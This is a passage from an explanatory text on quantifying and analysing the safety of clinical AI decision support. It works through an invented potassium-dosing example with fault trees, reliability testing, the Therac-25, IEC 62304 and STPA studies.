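Eighty-three cases support only one of the four numbers in the tree. To show that the clinician misses no more than 5 per cent of the model's errors, the hospital would need 60 model errors, with the clinician catching every one. If M is 0.02, collecting 60 errors takes about 3,000 recommendations. Planting errors is quicker, but clinicians who know about the test may be more alert than usual. Testing the dose check also requires 60 errors.

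The limit on D is much harder to demonstrate. Showing that no more than 1 record in 100,000 is wrong would take 300,000 records, each compared with something outside the record, without one discrepancy that matters. The model is the easiest part of the system to test, which may be why developers report much more about models than hospitals do about records. Even if each of the four limits is shown with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst can claim only 80 per cent confidence that all four hold.

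The hospital could instead test the whole system and count harmful doses. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets a target of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 recommendations with no harmful doses. This test needs no assumption about independence, because the model, the clinician, the dose check and the records work together as they normally would. But patients would have to receive the doses. If the risk were 0.00055, as in the original invented example, completing the test would harm about 16 patients.

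### Weighting errors by how often each input occurs

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this assumption explicitly. Its main examples are robots, but its procedure also starts with harm and derives a requirement for the model.

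The analysis begins with a hazard study. A team of experts goes through the system's data flows with a list of guide words, such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", and notes the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. The analyst then links causes to consequences in chains of events, and joins the chains with gates to form a fault tree. Next, the analyst sets a tolerable probability for the top event and works backward, trying different probabilities for the basic events until the combination is both safe enough and practical. This gives a limit on the model's probability of misclassification per random input, which is the chance that it mislabels the next input it receives in use.

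To estimate that probability, Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small cells and add up, over the cells:

share of inputs that fall in the cell × model's error rate in the cell

They call the shares the operational profile. If the only cells are the easy and hard patients from the invented two-model example, M is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.155 = 0.02.

The real cells are so small that most contain at most one labelled example. Dong and colleagues therefore generate many slight variants of the example, assume that the right answer stays the same, and count how often the model gets a variant wrong. The estimate covers robustness as well as accuracy. If a cell contains examples with conflicting labels, they cautiously set its error rate to 1. If it contains no examples, they take the model's own majority answer as correct. This can badly understate the error rate, because a model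 that was consistently wrong there would be given an error rate of 0. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it performs very badly.

They tried the method on an artificial set of points in a square and on two standard collections of images. For the images they trained one model normally and another on images altered to provoke errors, which is known as adversarial training:

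| Data and training | Error on ordinary test set | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the points, the estimate would have been only 0.30 per cent if every cell had counted equally. It rose to 0.49 per cent because the model made most of its errors in the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common. For the photographs, the normally trained model did better on the ordinary accuracy test, but the adversarially trained model did better on the new estimate, by a factor of three. A buyer who relied on accuracy alone would choose the model that is more sensitive to small disturbances.

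The estimate for the digits is a reason for caution. It is one-fiftieth of the ordinary error rate, and Dong and colleagues infer from their results that the method gave very unequal weights to different inputs. An estimate this low is only as reliable as those weights, so in a hospital someone would have to show that the inputs treated as rare really are rare.

Dong and colleagues completed only part of the procedure for the two robots. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. Its fault tree has "loss of a safe distance" as the top event and misclassification of an object as one of the causes. Dong and colleagues suggest basing a target on the safety record of human divers, but note that there may not be enough data. Without a target, they never calculate a limit for the model. The other robot was a real vehicle that reads traffic signs. Adversarial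 training reduced its average precision, a measure of how well it detects the signs, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust.

Dong and colleagues' healthcare case is CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. They compared their estimate of its reliability with one from 100,000 random samples and found the two equivalent. The larger the disturbance to the inputs, the less reliable the model was. These results support the arithmetic of the method. However, the case includes no hazard study, fault tree or target, so it does not show how reliable CORONET has to be for patients to be safe.

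The method is also difficult to use in medicine. It relies on the observation that in image collections, pictures of different things are always some minimum distance apart, so a small change never alters the right answer. But two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, as when 10 in 100 turn out to be ill after an estimate of 10 per cent. Near a treatment threshold, a tiny change in a blood result also alters the right recommendation.

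### Other hospitals, later years and subgroups

Suppose the invented potassium model passes its test at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients are hard cases, and a second hospital wants to use the result. The second hospital has a large kidney unit, and 30 per cent of its patients are hard cases. The model has the same error rate for each kind of patient at both hospitals, but at the second M is 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.05, which is above the limit of 0.036. M would exceed the limit at any hospital where more than about 21 per cent of patients are hard cases.

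The second hospital can do this sum itself if the first publishes its error rates by type of patient. The adjustment works only if the error rate within each type is the same in both places. The rates will differ if the hospitals measure kidney function differently, or if staff at one leave fields blank that staff at the other fill in. Differences between hospitals can be large. The second Epic sepsis model, for example, needed a threshold of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another.

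A hospital's operational profile also changes over time. If the hospital opens a kidney unit, changes its laboratory or begins to treat older patients, last year's test no longer matches how the model is used. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper written mainly by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, gives a reason why this matters more for learned components than for other software. A learned component's behaviour depends on its training data, which are only a sample of the possible inputs.

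The rule of three also requires test cases to be independent, and cases from one hospital may not be. If a model always gets the dose wrong for dialysis patients, 20 recommendations for one such patient reveal the same error 20 times. Likewise, 83 correct recommendations for ten patients provide about as much evidence as a number of independent cases closer to 10 than to 83.

Even in the first hospital, the average conceals a problem. With D at 0.00001, two independent checks and the same invented error rates, the results are:

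| Patients | Model's error rate | Chance of a harmful dose | Meets the target of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | yes |
| Easy (90%) | 0.005 | 1 in 44,000 | yes |
| Hard (10%) | 0.155 | 1 in 2,500 | no |

The hard patients face four times the risk the hospital has declared tolerable. Their actual risk could be even higher, because clinicians, like the dermatologists who worked with CORA, tend to do worse on the cases the model gets wrong.

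A random test of 83 patients would include only about eight hard ones. To apply the rule of three to hard patients separately, the hospital needs 83 of them, or about 830 patients if it selects them at random. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients, it needs about 8,300. It can save effort by recruiting more patients from small groups, then using the operational profile to calculate the average. But it has to think of the groups first, and it won't count patients on a particular drug separately unless someone suspects that the model fails for them.

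### Where the target comes from

The target of 1 in 10,000 was invented, and no authority has set a real one. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use in other fields, and each leads to a different kind of answer.

One way to set the reliability target is to require that the new system be at least as safe as what it replaces. French law requires this of railway technology, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a related rule that a manufacturer must show a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For AI, Dong and colleagues think the most promising comparison is with average human performance. This is attractive because patients are no worse off if the comparison is fair. But hospitals rarely know how often their clinicians make harmful errors, and the reviewers of the Nairobi records often disagreed about whether a treatment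 was wrong.

The comparison also has to be between finished decisions. Suppose, with another invented number, that clinicians working without the potassium system give a harmful dose in 1 case in 1,000. The original system's rate of 0.00055 is little more than half that, although it is 5.5 times the target of 1 in 10,000. Half of the clinicians' harmful doses would come from wrong records, which mislead people whether or not they use a model. A hospital that compared the model's error rate of 0.02 with the clinicians' 0.001 would wrongly conclude that the system is less safe, because the model's errors are counted before anyone has checked its output.

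Another principle, which comes from British law, is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. It sets no numerical limit. Applying it means judging whether a further reduction in risk would be worth its cost, and fault trees are well suited to this. In the original invented system, halving the number of wrong records would prevent ten times as many harmful doses as halving the model's errors, so at equal cost the hospital should improve the records first. Even after meeting its target, the hospital should keep reducing risk if another cheap improvement is available.

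A rate can also sound safer than it is. A hospital that makes 100 recommendations a day makes 36,500 a year, so with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 per recommendation, it should expect three or four harmful doses every year. The people who set the target should see both the rate and the expected number of harmful doses per year.

### How far testing can go

Some industries require failure rates too low to confirm by testing. The Johner Institute gives the requirement for civil aviation as one failure in a billion operating hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

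Littlewood and Strigini made this argument for software in 1993. They noted that if all you know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only about even. Butler and Finelli showed in the same year that combining several programs of modest reliability does not get around this, because confirming that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as the original problem.

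A potassium model does not need to be as reliable as aviation systems. Even the strictest limit in the example, 0.00009 for a model with no checks, would take 33,000 cases to demonstrate, and a large health system could collect that many. Having experts judge each one would be expensive but possible. Testing is less practical for the rarest and worst errors. A hospital would need 3 million cases to show that the model recommends an immediately fatal dose no more than once in a million cases. A fixed ceiling on the dose is a more realistic way to prevent such errors, because engineers can verify it by reading a few lines of code.

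### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some patients died and others were seriously injured.

AECL had drawn a fault tree for the machine in 1983. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The tree assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to the event "computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "computer selects wrong mode". AECL's report gave no justification for either number.

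By the rule of three, supporting a probability of 1 in 100 billion would need 300 billion uses without an error. Under an OR gate, an event that unlikely adds practically nothing to the total, so the analysis focused on mechanical and electrical parts instead of the computer. In two of the accidents, an operator corrected an entry so quickly that the software missed part of the change and left the machine set up partly for one kind of beam and partly for another, a fault that no value for random noise could have represented.

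Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains why the analysts trusted the software. Much of it came from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had run for years without detectable errors. But the Therac-20 also had independent hardware interlocks, which block the beam when the settings are unsafe. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's software had the same fault, but that it blew fuses instead of injuring patients. The years of safe operation were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL removed most of this protection from the Therac-25 but still trusted the software.

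AECL kept making unsupported numerical claims for a time after the accidents began. After the second accident, it blamed a switch, modified it, and announced that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but four more accidents followed.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that in a later, more cautious analysis, AECL gave every software event the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour, based on the machine's history. The article objects that this is like giving every fault in a car the same failure rate, but agrees with AECL that the tree was still useful for showing which single and combined failures could cause an accident. A consultant hired by AECL inspected the code and found no faulty path in the functions that control the beam's scanning and energy, but the code was too complex for the inspection to provide much confidence in them. AECL therefore acknowledged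 that the software's reliability could not be quantified and added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, which was probably the decision that helped patients most.

Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 fairly unusual because coding errors played a part. They write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle a situation. For example, a potassium model whose specification omitted dialysis could still pass every test derived from that specification.

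### Assuming that the software will fail

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) took the opposite approach to the 1983 tree in IEC 62304, its 2006 standard for medical device software. According to the Johner Institute, that edition required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of failure for software that could cause a hazard by departing from its specification, because there was no agreed way to estimate the actual probability.

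An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), revised the rules for sorting software into three safety classes. The classes depend on the worst harm that could result if the software contributes to a dangerous situation, after allowing for protective measures outside the software:

- Class A: the remaining risk is acceptable, or the software cannot contribute to a dangerous situation at all.
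- Class B: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The class determines how much the manufacturer has to do and document during development. Manufacturers still have to assume that the software fails, but the Johner Institute stresses that this assumption applies only to the classification. They may use lower probabilities elsewhere in the risk analysis.

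Applying the assumption to the potassium tree means setting M to 1. With two independent checks and D at 0.00001, the invented system would then give a harmful dose in about 1 case in 400, which is 25 times the target. With a highly dependent clinician, the rate would be 1 in 38. The software belongs in class C because the dose could kill.

Manufacturers may lower the class by adding protection outside the software, and the 2015 amendment lists hardware, independent software and healthcare procedures as examples. A clinician's review is a healthcare procedure, so a manufacturer could cite it to justify less rigorous development. That would be a mistake if clinicians tend to accept whatever the software recommends, because the lower class would depend on an AND gate that nobody had tested.

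The current edition of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment. The second edition, IEC's *Health software*, is in draft, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute thought it might not be published until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, the upper one covering the present classes B and C. A system like the potassium example would be in the upper level unless the manufacturer could show that outside checks made the remaining risk acceptable.

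IEC 62304 relies on a broader standard, ISO 14971, for risk management. Under its third edition, from 2019, manufacturers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If they cannot estimate a probability, they must list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. To reduce risk, they must consider safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. In 2023 the US and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published joint guidance, BS/AAMI 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance covers hazards such as biased data and users who trust the software too much, but it keeps the same process and prescribes no error rate.

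### Which approach should an analyst use?

Assuming failure is practical because it needs no data and nobody can manipulate it. Had AECL set the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" to 1, its tree would have shown how little protected the patient from a computer error. But the assumption gives the same answer for a good model and a terrible one, so a hospital can't use it to choose between products or to decide whether an improvement is worth paying for. The Johner Institute argues that, for software sold by itself, the assumption makes nearly every risk look unacceptable.

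The Johner Institute suggests estimating the failure probability instead. If a manufacturer follows the standards and runs nearly all of the code during testing, the institute considers it reasonable to assume a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use for new software, and at most 1 in 1,000 for software with a good record. These are rules of thumb for conventional programs, and they don't carry over to a learned model. A test can run every line of a model's code without revealing what it will recommend for a dialysis patient, because what the model has learned is not in the code. The Therac-20 shows the danger of relying on a good record.

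On the other hand, a learned model's errors are often common enough to count, while the failures of a well-made conventional program may be too rare to measure. An M of 0.02, for example, shows up within a few hundred cases. An analyst can therefore start with M at 1, to see which checks the patient's safety depends on, and then replace it with the upper limit that testing supports. That limit is about 0.03 after 100 error-free cases and about 0.003 after 1,000. With no test cases, the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which is the value IEC 62304 assumes.

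## What does a fault tree leave out?

A test can put a limit on M because the tree already contains the event "the model makes an error". An event left out of the tree has, in effect, a probability of zero. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) argues that fault trees miss a class of causes in this way because engineers draw them to find parts that fail. She agrees that parts still fail, but says that more and more accidents come from parts that each work as intended and are dangerous together.

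### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Software is her main example. It does not wear out, and it usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She cites the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, where developers had deliberately given the control software features that made the reaction harder for the operators to control, so more reliable software would not have helped. In *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues give the hospital example of a badly designed record system that reliably keeps allergy information from reaching the pharmacist.

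Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system enforces constraints on its own behaviour, such as "no patient with high potassium receives more potassium". An accident means the system failed to enforce a constraint, whether because a part broke, a person had the wrong information or nobody was responsible.

Fault trees can include more than broken parts. In the potassium tree, a wrong record (D) harms the patient even though the model, the clinician and the dose check all work as intended. An analyst can also write "the rule does what it was designed to do" as a basic event. Leveson's criticism therefore applies less to the gates than to how engineers find the events to put under them. It is still serious, because someone who asks how each part can fail is unlikely to think of a part that contributes to harm while working as designed.

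### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find such causes. It has five steps, illustrated here with the invented potassium system:

1. Losses. The people with a stake in the system list what they want to prevent. Injury to a patient comes first, but the list can include staff burnout or long waits.
2. Hazards. The analyst names the states of the system that could lead to a loss in the worst case, such as "a patient with high potassium is about to receive more". A hazard need not involve a fault. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an analysis of a radiotherapy technique, lists the possibility that adapting the treatment does not improve the outcome.
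3. Control structure. The analyst draws who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands and receives feedback, and it decides what to do from its process model, meaning what it takes the current state of affairs to be. The clinician is one controller. Others are the team that sets the dose limits and the managers who decide how many people that team has.
4. Unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
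5. Loss scenarios. The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The controller may have had good information and decided badly, or the feedback may have been wrong or missing. A correct command may also have failed to arrive, or had no effect when it did.

The fourth step looks like this for the potassium dose:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician does not order potassium for a patient who needs it |
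| Given | The clinician confirms a dose for a patient whose level is already high |
| Wrong time or order | The clinician confirms a dose before the new blood result arrives |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nurse leaves a potassium drip running after the level is back to normal |

The first row is an error of omission, which needed a separate fault tree. STPA covers both kinds of error in one pass because the analyst has to fill in every row.

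### Decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs

*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system. The analysis covers the VA's rule-based alerts and reminders, the IT team that maintains the rules, the councils of clinicians that request them and the clinicians who see the results. Leveson co-wrote the report, so it is not an independent test of STPA.

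Three or four people look after about 4,000 rules. They usually learn that a rule is broken only when a clinician chooses to report it. The detailed logs disappear after 30 days, and the Boston hospital whose thyroid reminder failed for 39 months could not have reconstructed the failure from such logs. No one owns a rule once it is live, so no one is responsible for finding outdated rules when clinical guidelines change.

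From a longer list of unsafe control actions, Thomas and colleagues selected 13 and worked out scenarios for them. These are three of the scenarios:

- The server is overloaded, so the software silently skips some of its checks and the clinician sees no alert.
- A clinician orders two drugs that should not go together, but the software compares each one only with drugs already in the record.
- A trainee does the same task as a fully qualified doctor but does not see the same alerts.

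They do not estimate how often any of these happens or how many patients it has harmed. Their five recommendations are to give every rule an owner, to look for problems before users report them, to coordinate updates with the software's vendor, to hire enough staff, and to check, when something goes wrong, whether rules played a part. Looking for problems includes doing a hazard analysis before a system goes live, which they believe no government rule requires.

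One finding that fits Leveson's argument especially well concerns a VA rule that copies each patient's latest measured weight into the field that determines doses. Staff on hospital wards value the rule because doctors there often forget to enter a dosing weight and VA nurses are not allowed to. But oncologists want to keep one weight fixed for a course of chemotherapy. If their patient visits a primary care clinic, the rule overwrites that weight, and staff have to review the treatment plan by hand.

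As a fault tree, the problem looks like this:

- A patient receives a chemotherapy dose that departs from the plan (AND gate)
  - A primary care clinic records a new weight
  - The rule copies it into the dosing field
  - Nobody corrects the plan before treatment

The tree's only minimal cut set has three events, but this is less protection than it appears, because the first event is routine and the second follows automatically. The manual review is therefore the only safeguard for a patient who visits primary care during treatment. The tree shows this more clearly than a list of scenarios would.

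The tree doesn't show why the rule exists. Switching the rule off would break the cut set, so an analyst with only this tree would probably recommend that. On the wards, it would cause more doses based on an old or missing weight, which is the top event of another tree. Neither tree shows that the two groups of doctors want opposite things from one data field, or that nobody is responsible for resolving the conflict. This lack of responsibility is easier to see in the control structure, because both groups' requests go to the same IT team. Two separate fields might satisfy everyone.

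### Computer-aided diagnosis

The VA study covers fixed rules. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to a system whose learned model classifies medical images for a clinician who makes the final diagnosis. The analysis covers only how the clinician and the system interact, leaving out bad data and faults in the algorithm. It identifies five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, and derives six design guidelines, such as showing the model's confidence and letting clinicians ask for further explanation.

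Two of the hazards are opposites. Clinicians may rely on the system too much, or they may distrust it and ignore correct answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the tree is:

- The clinician makes the wrong diagnosis (OR gate)
  - Too much trust (AND gate)
    - The model is wrong
    - The clinician accepts its answer
  - Too little trust (AND gate)
    - The model is right
    - The clinician rejects its answer

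The fault tree includes both hazards, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, but omits the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and that clinicians accept half of its wrong answers and reject 1 per cent of its right ones. They then make the wrong diagnosis in 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.98 per cent of cases. Now suppose a warning makes them more sceptical, so that they accept half as many wrong answers but reject twice as many right ones. The total rises to 2.46 per cent. An analyst who changed only the branch for accepting wrong answers would have predicted a fall to 1.48 per cent.

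The guidelines have not yet been tested with clinicians. Hagiwara and colleagues built a prototype that warns of doubtful cases by comparing two methods of showing which parts of an image influenced the model. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, the overlap between the two methods averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers count 0.4 or less as low agreement, so the great majority of images would trigger a warning. Their example of a suspicious case scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. Another pair of methods, which compares concepts instead of image regions, agreed more, averaging 0.70. The researchers did not measure whether diagnoses with low agreement were wrong more often.

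### When a more sensitive model leaves more patients untreated

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings may begin to dismiss the useful ones too, which is known as alert fatigue. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, identify it as a loss scenario in their analysis of a Dutch model meant to warn of sepsis in premature babies. Alert fatigue is a feedback loop, because each alert affects how much clinicians trust the alerts, which affects how they respond to the next one.

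The invented hospital with two thresholds shows what this does to a fault tree. Take 10,000 of its patients, 500 of whom are ill. M is again the model's error, here missing an ill patient, and C is the clinician's, here dismissing a correct alert. If nobody notices the illness without an alert, the chance that an ill patient goes untreated is:

M + (1 − M) × C

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold, C unchanged | Lower threshold, C rises |
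|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 950 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Ill patients the model misses | 100 (M = 20%) | 50 (M = 10%) | 50 (M = 10%) |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 40 (C = 10%) | 45 (C = 10%) | 135 (C = 30%) |
| Ill patients untreated | 140 | 95 | 185 |

An analyst who keeps C fixed will report that the lower threshold prevents almost a third of the omissions. But if the extra false alerts lead clinicians to dismiss 30 per cent of correct alerts, the number of untreated patients rises by almost a third instead. The lower threshold helps only if C stays below 20 per cent. A hospital that noticed the extra untreated patients might lower the threshold again, which would leave even more patients untreated.

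The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, is a poor measure of C. It is about 90 per cent at the VA, but Thomas and colleagues call this figure "not clean" because it includes informational alerts whose only button is "OK". The rate also includes false alerts, which clinicians are right to dismiss. To measure C, someone has to judge which alerts were correct, as expert reviewers did in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult.

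C can also fall, as it probably did in the Nairobi clinics after they improved the tool and coached their staff. In the VA scenarios, serious and trivial alerts look the same, and faulty updates have reduced clinicians' trust in the system; both may also affect C. A fault tree gives the right answer for any threshold if the analyst knows C at that threshold, but it cannot predict C, so a hospital that changes a threshold has to measure C again.

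### Order and timing

An AND gate does not represent the sequence in which its inputs occur. In a hospital, that sequence can determine whether a check works. For example, the VA list of unsafe control actions includes software that blocks an order only after the clinician has signed and submitted it.

In the potassium example, a test of fresh blood missed only 5 per cent of wrong records, on the assumption that the nurse waits for the result. Suppose that the nurse does not wait. The result takes 30 minutes on average and the nurse gives the dose after 60 minutes on average, and both times vary randomly, with a constant chance per minute (all invented). The chance that the dose comes first is:

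(1/60) / (1/60 + 1/30) = 1/3

The test now fails to protect the patient in 37 per cent of cases (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.05) instead of 5 per cent. The chance of a harmful dose from a wrong record rises from 0.000025 to about 0.00018, although the laboratory is as accurate as before.

Dynamic fault trees have extra gates for cases where the order of events matters. The output of a priority AND gate occurs only if its inputs occur in a given order, and other gates represent spare parts that take over after a failure. The algebra for ordinary trees can't represent order, so analysts instead simulate the system or calculate the probability of every state it can be in. The number of states grows quickly with the number of parts.

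*Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes another remedy, the timed failure propagation graph, which engineers have tried out on European space missions. Each arrow in the graph, from a failure to its effect, has a shortest and a longest delay and applies only in certain modes of operation. In a hospital, one mode could be a night shift without a pharmacist. For a single check, it is simpler to add the basic event "the nurse gives the dose before the result arrives" to an ordinary tree and work out its probability separately, as above.

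### Nobody can list everything

A fault tree leaves out any event that its builders did not think of, and different people think of different events. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies. In one of them, three sites analysed the same type of treatment and listed 135, 104 and 146 possible failures. Real differences between the sites may explain part of this variation.

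STPA has the same limitation. Thomas and colleagues warn that neither their unsafe control actions nor their scenarios are exhaustive. Hagiwara and colleagues admit that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but in the same sentence they claim to cover every relevant interaction failure, which they cannot know. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that standard STPA found only some of the hazards that an extended version, DeepSTPA, found, though DeepSTPA's own creators made the comparison. DeepSTPA also examines how developers build the model and what happens inside it, but it takes longer.

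If two teams list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. Together the teams have found 65, so 15 are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because a hazard that one team overlooks tends to be hard for the other to find, just as two models tend to be wrong about the same patients.

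### Which method finds more?

Hindmarsh and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the studies used failure mode and effects analysis, and only 10 per cent used STPA. One study, by Pawlicki and colleagues in 2016, used both on the same process, radiosurgery, which treats a small target with precisely aimed radiation:

| Method | What it found | Ranked as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | 132 failure modes | 8 |
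| STPA | 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios | no ranking |

STPA's 472 scenarios can't be compared directly with the 132 failure modes, because a failure mode can have several causes. Another study in the review found 165 causes for 57 failure modes, and at that rate the 132 failure modes would have about 380 causes. *A system safety approach* (2019) also reports that STPA found more causal scenarios than failure mode and effects analysis for a tomographic radiotherapy system. The review lists no study that compares STPA with a fault tree of the same process. In a review of hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the older methods had overlooked.

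A clinic that finds more scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. A 2022 Turkish fault tree analysis of radiotherapy, also in the review, found 87 cut sets and used experts' probability estimates to pick out the top five. STPA provides no probabilities and no such ranking. Ranking matters because, as Hindmarsh and colleagues found, the remedies that hazard studies recommend tend to add to the department's workload. A clinic that tried to act on 472 scenarios could exhaust the staff it relies on to catch errors.

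Leveson would answer that a ranking is no better than its probabilities. She defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by how likely failures are. The Therac-25 tree supports her distrust of the probabilities, since a computer error ranked near the bottom of the list because of an unexplained figure. But an analyst who distrusts the probabilities can still rank the cut sets by size, or set a doubtful probability to 1 and see what changes.

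The two methods work well in sequence, with a hazard study supplying the events and a fault tree combining them, as Dong and colleagues do. At least eight of the radiotherapy studies in the review similarly pair a fault tree with failure mode and effects analysis, and STPA could supply the events instead.

Two of the VA scenarios show how this would work for the potassium system. In the first, an overloaded server makes the software skip the dose check. In the second, a clinician types a drug from an outside doctor into a free-text note, where no rule can find it. If the drug is a potassium supplement, the structured record is wrong and a harmful dose looks right, so the scenario adds to D. With invented frequencies, and assuming as before that a wrong record defeats every check:

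| Scenario added to the tree | How often it occurs | Change in the tree | Chance of a harmful dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.00055 |
| Server skips the dose check | 1 in 100 recommendations | R rises from 0.05 to 0.0595 | 0.00056 |
| Supplement is only in a free-text note | 1 in 10,000 recommendations | D rises from 0.0005 to 0.0006 | 0.00065 |

The server problem is 100 times as common as the free-text note problem, but the free-text note adds about ten times as much harm, because the clinician can still catch the model's errors when the dose check is down. The hospital should fix how staff record outside drugs first.
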